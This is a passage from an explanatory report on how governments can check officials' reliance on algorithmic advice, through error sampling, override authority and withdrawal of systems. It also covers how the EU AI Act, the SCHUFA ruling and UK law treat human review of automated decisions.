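These experiments changed what a person saw on a screen. An agency also decides how much time officials have, whether they get the chance to learn from their mistakes, and whether to use the system at all. Governments have tried changing some of these conditions, but rarely in a way that shows the effect on reliance.

| Measure | Experience in government | Still untested or only proposed |
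|---|---|---|
| Check random samples of decisions | US states do this for SNAP, including denials | Using the samples to measure reliance on AI advice |
| Return the results to officials | No trial among the studies described here | Whether officials then follow AI advice more accurately |
| Lighter caseloads | No trial among the studies described here | Whether extra time helps officials catch AI errors |
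| Real authority to override | Allegheny County screeners overrode many wrong scores | Whether making overrides easier improves decisions |
| Withdraw the system | Michigan and New York City did so after public criticism | A limit on errors, set before launch |

Random sampling is the first step, because the other measures depend on knowing where the errors are. Suppose experienced staff decide 400 randomly chosen closed claims again, without seeing the system's advice, and find that it was right on 360. The agency then knows the system's accuracy to within about three percentage points. But only 40 claims had wrong advice, so the agency knows less precisely how often officials catch errors. If they had caught 12 of the 40, the true rate could be about 14 points above or below 30%. Narrowing that margin to five points would take about 3,200 claims. Planting errors in test files would take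 less work, although officials who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual.

The sample has to include refusals, because appeals reveal only the errors that people contest. Officials also need results for whole groups of claims, such as how many wrong recommendations they followed for self-employed people. A single memorable case can mislead them, as happened with some of the bail judges.

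Lighter caseloads are probably the most expensive measure. Cutting a caseworker's load from 40 files to 30 would give her a third more time for each, but the agency would need a third more caseworkers. It could save money by giving the extra time only to claims that the samples show the system handles badly.

Officials may be formally allowed to override a system but find it burdensome to do so. Agudo and colleagues report that officials using RisCanvi disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Another person has to approve any change an official makes to the system's estimate, while agreeing with it requires no approval. The low rate of disagreement doesn't prove over-reliance, since a high-risk rating can be reasonable even for a prisoner who never reoffends. But an agency could remove the imbalance by reviewing a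 random sample of agreements as closely as it reviews overrides.

An AI system could also give officials information without a recommendation. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who chose whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their choices showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. People kept to their original, unbiased decisions when the same kind of system only flagged a feature of the case. However, officials may ignore useful flags too.

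If officials still can't detect a system's errors, the agency may have to withdraw it. But a system that makes a few undetectable errors could still be worth keeping if it prevents many more mistakes by officials. The case for withdrawal is stronger when the system is below its break-even accuracy, or when its errors fall heavily on people who can't easily recover from them. Sometimes the agency can avoid withdrawal by checking the system's results against a second source of evidence. For example, HMRC's payroll check identified thousands of working families whom the travel data had wrongly flagged.

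### What the law asks of human reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on output automatically or too much. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

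For uses such as benefits, the 2026 amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. Awareness of a problem is also a modest standard. Most people in the second city-photograph experiment knew that their AI's confidence scores were inaccurate, but knowing this did not improve their decisions.

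Some protections in data protection law depend on whether a human made the decision at all. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the rules on automated decisions covered SCHUFA if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. It reasoned that otherwise neither company would owe her the protections that come with such decisions.

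The GDPR generally forbids fully automated decisions with serious effects, but it makes exceptions, including for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A welfare office could therefore use a score that settles most claims if legislation allowed it. The court did not set a rate of agreement above which reliance is too strong. A caseworker who agrees with 97% of recommendations may be carefully checking an excellent system or approving recommendations without reading them, and we would have to look at how she works to know which.

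Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act permits more such decisions than the earlier law did, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records in a disability claim. People must be able to learn about a significant automated decision, respond to it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

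Under this definition, HMRC's child benefit suspensions would probably not count as human decisions just because a member of staff carried out each one, since the staff had nothing to check the flags against.

### Can people do what oversight rules expect?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that people mostly can't oversee these algorithms effectively. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to catch errors and bias that experiments show people often miss. Agudo and colleagues cite Green's point that judging an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one's own.

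Green also argues that these policies do harm by making faulty systems look safe. An agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who signs each decision, then blame the official when the algorithm fails. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before the public reviews and approves the plan.

Human review sometimes catches errors, as it did in Allegheny County, and leaving decisions to a computer alone can be worse. In Michigan, fraud findings were false about half as often when staff had played some part as when the computer decided alone. A reviewer also gives people someone to show evidence to, such as invoices, which matters even if the reviewer would never have spotted the error without it.

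This reply supports keeping reviewers but doesn't provide the evidence Green demands that they work. In Michigan, thousands of people were falsely accused even though staff were involved, and those cases would have counted as properly reviewed under a rule that required only a human signature. None of the three legal tests specifies what share of errors reviewers must catch. But Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a court could interpret that to mean an agency must show that its reviewers notice when the system is wrong.
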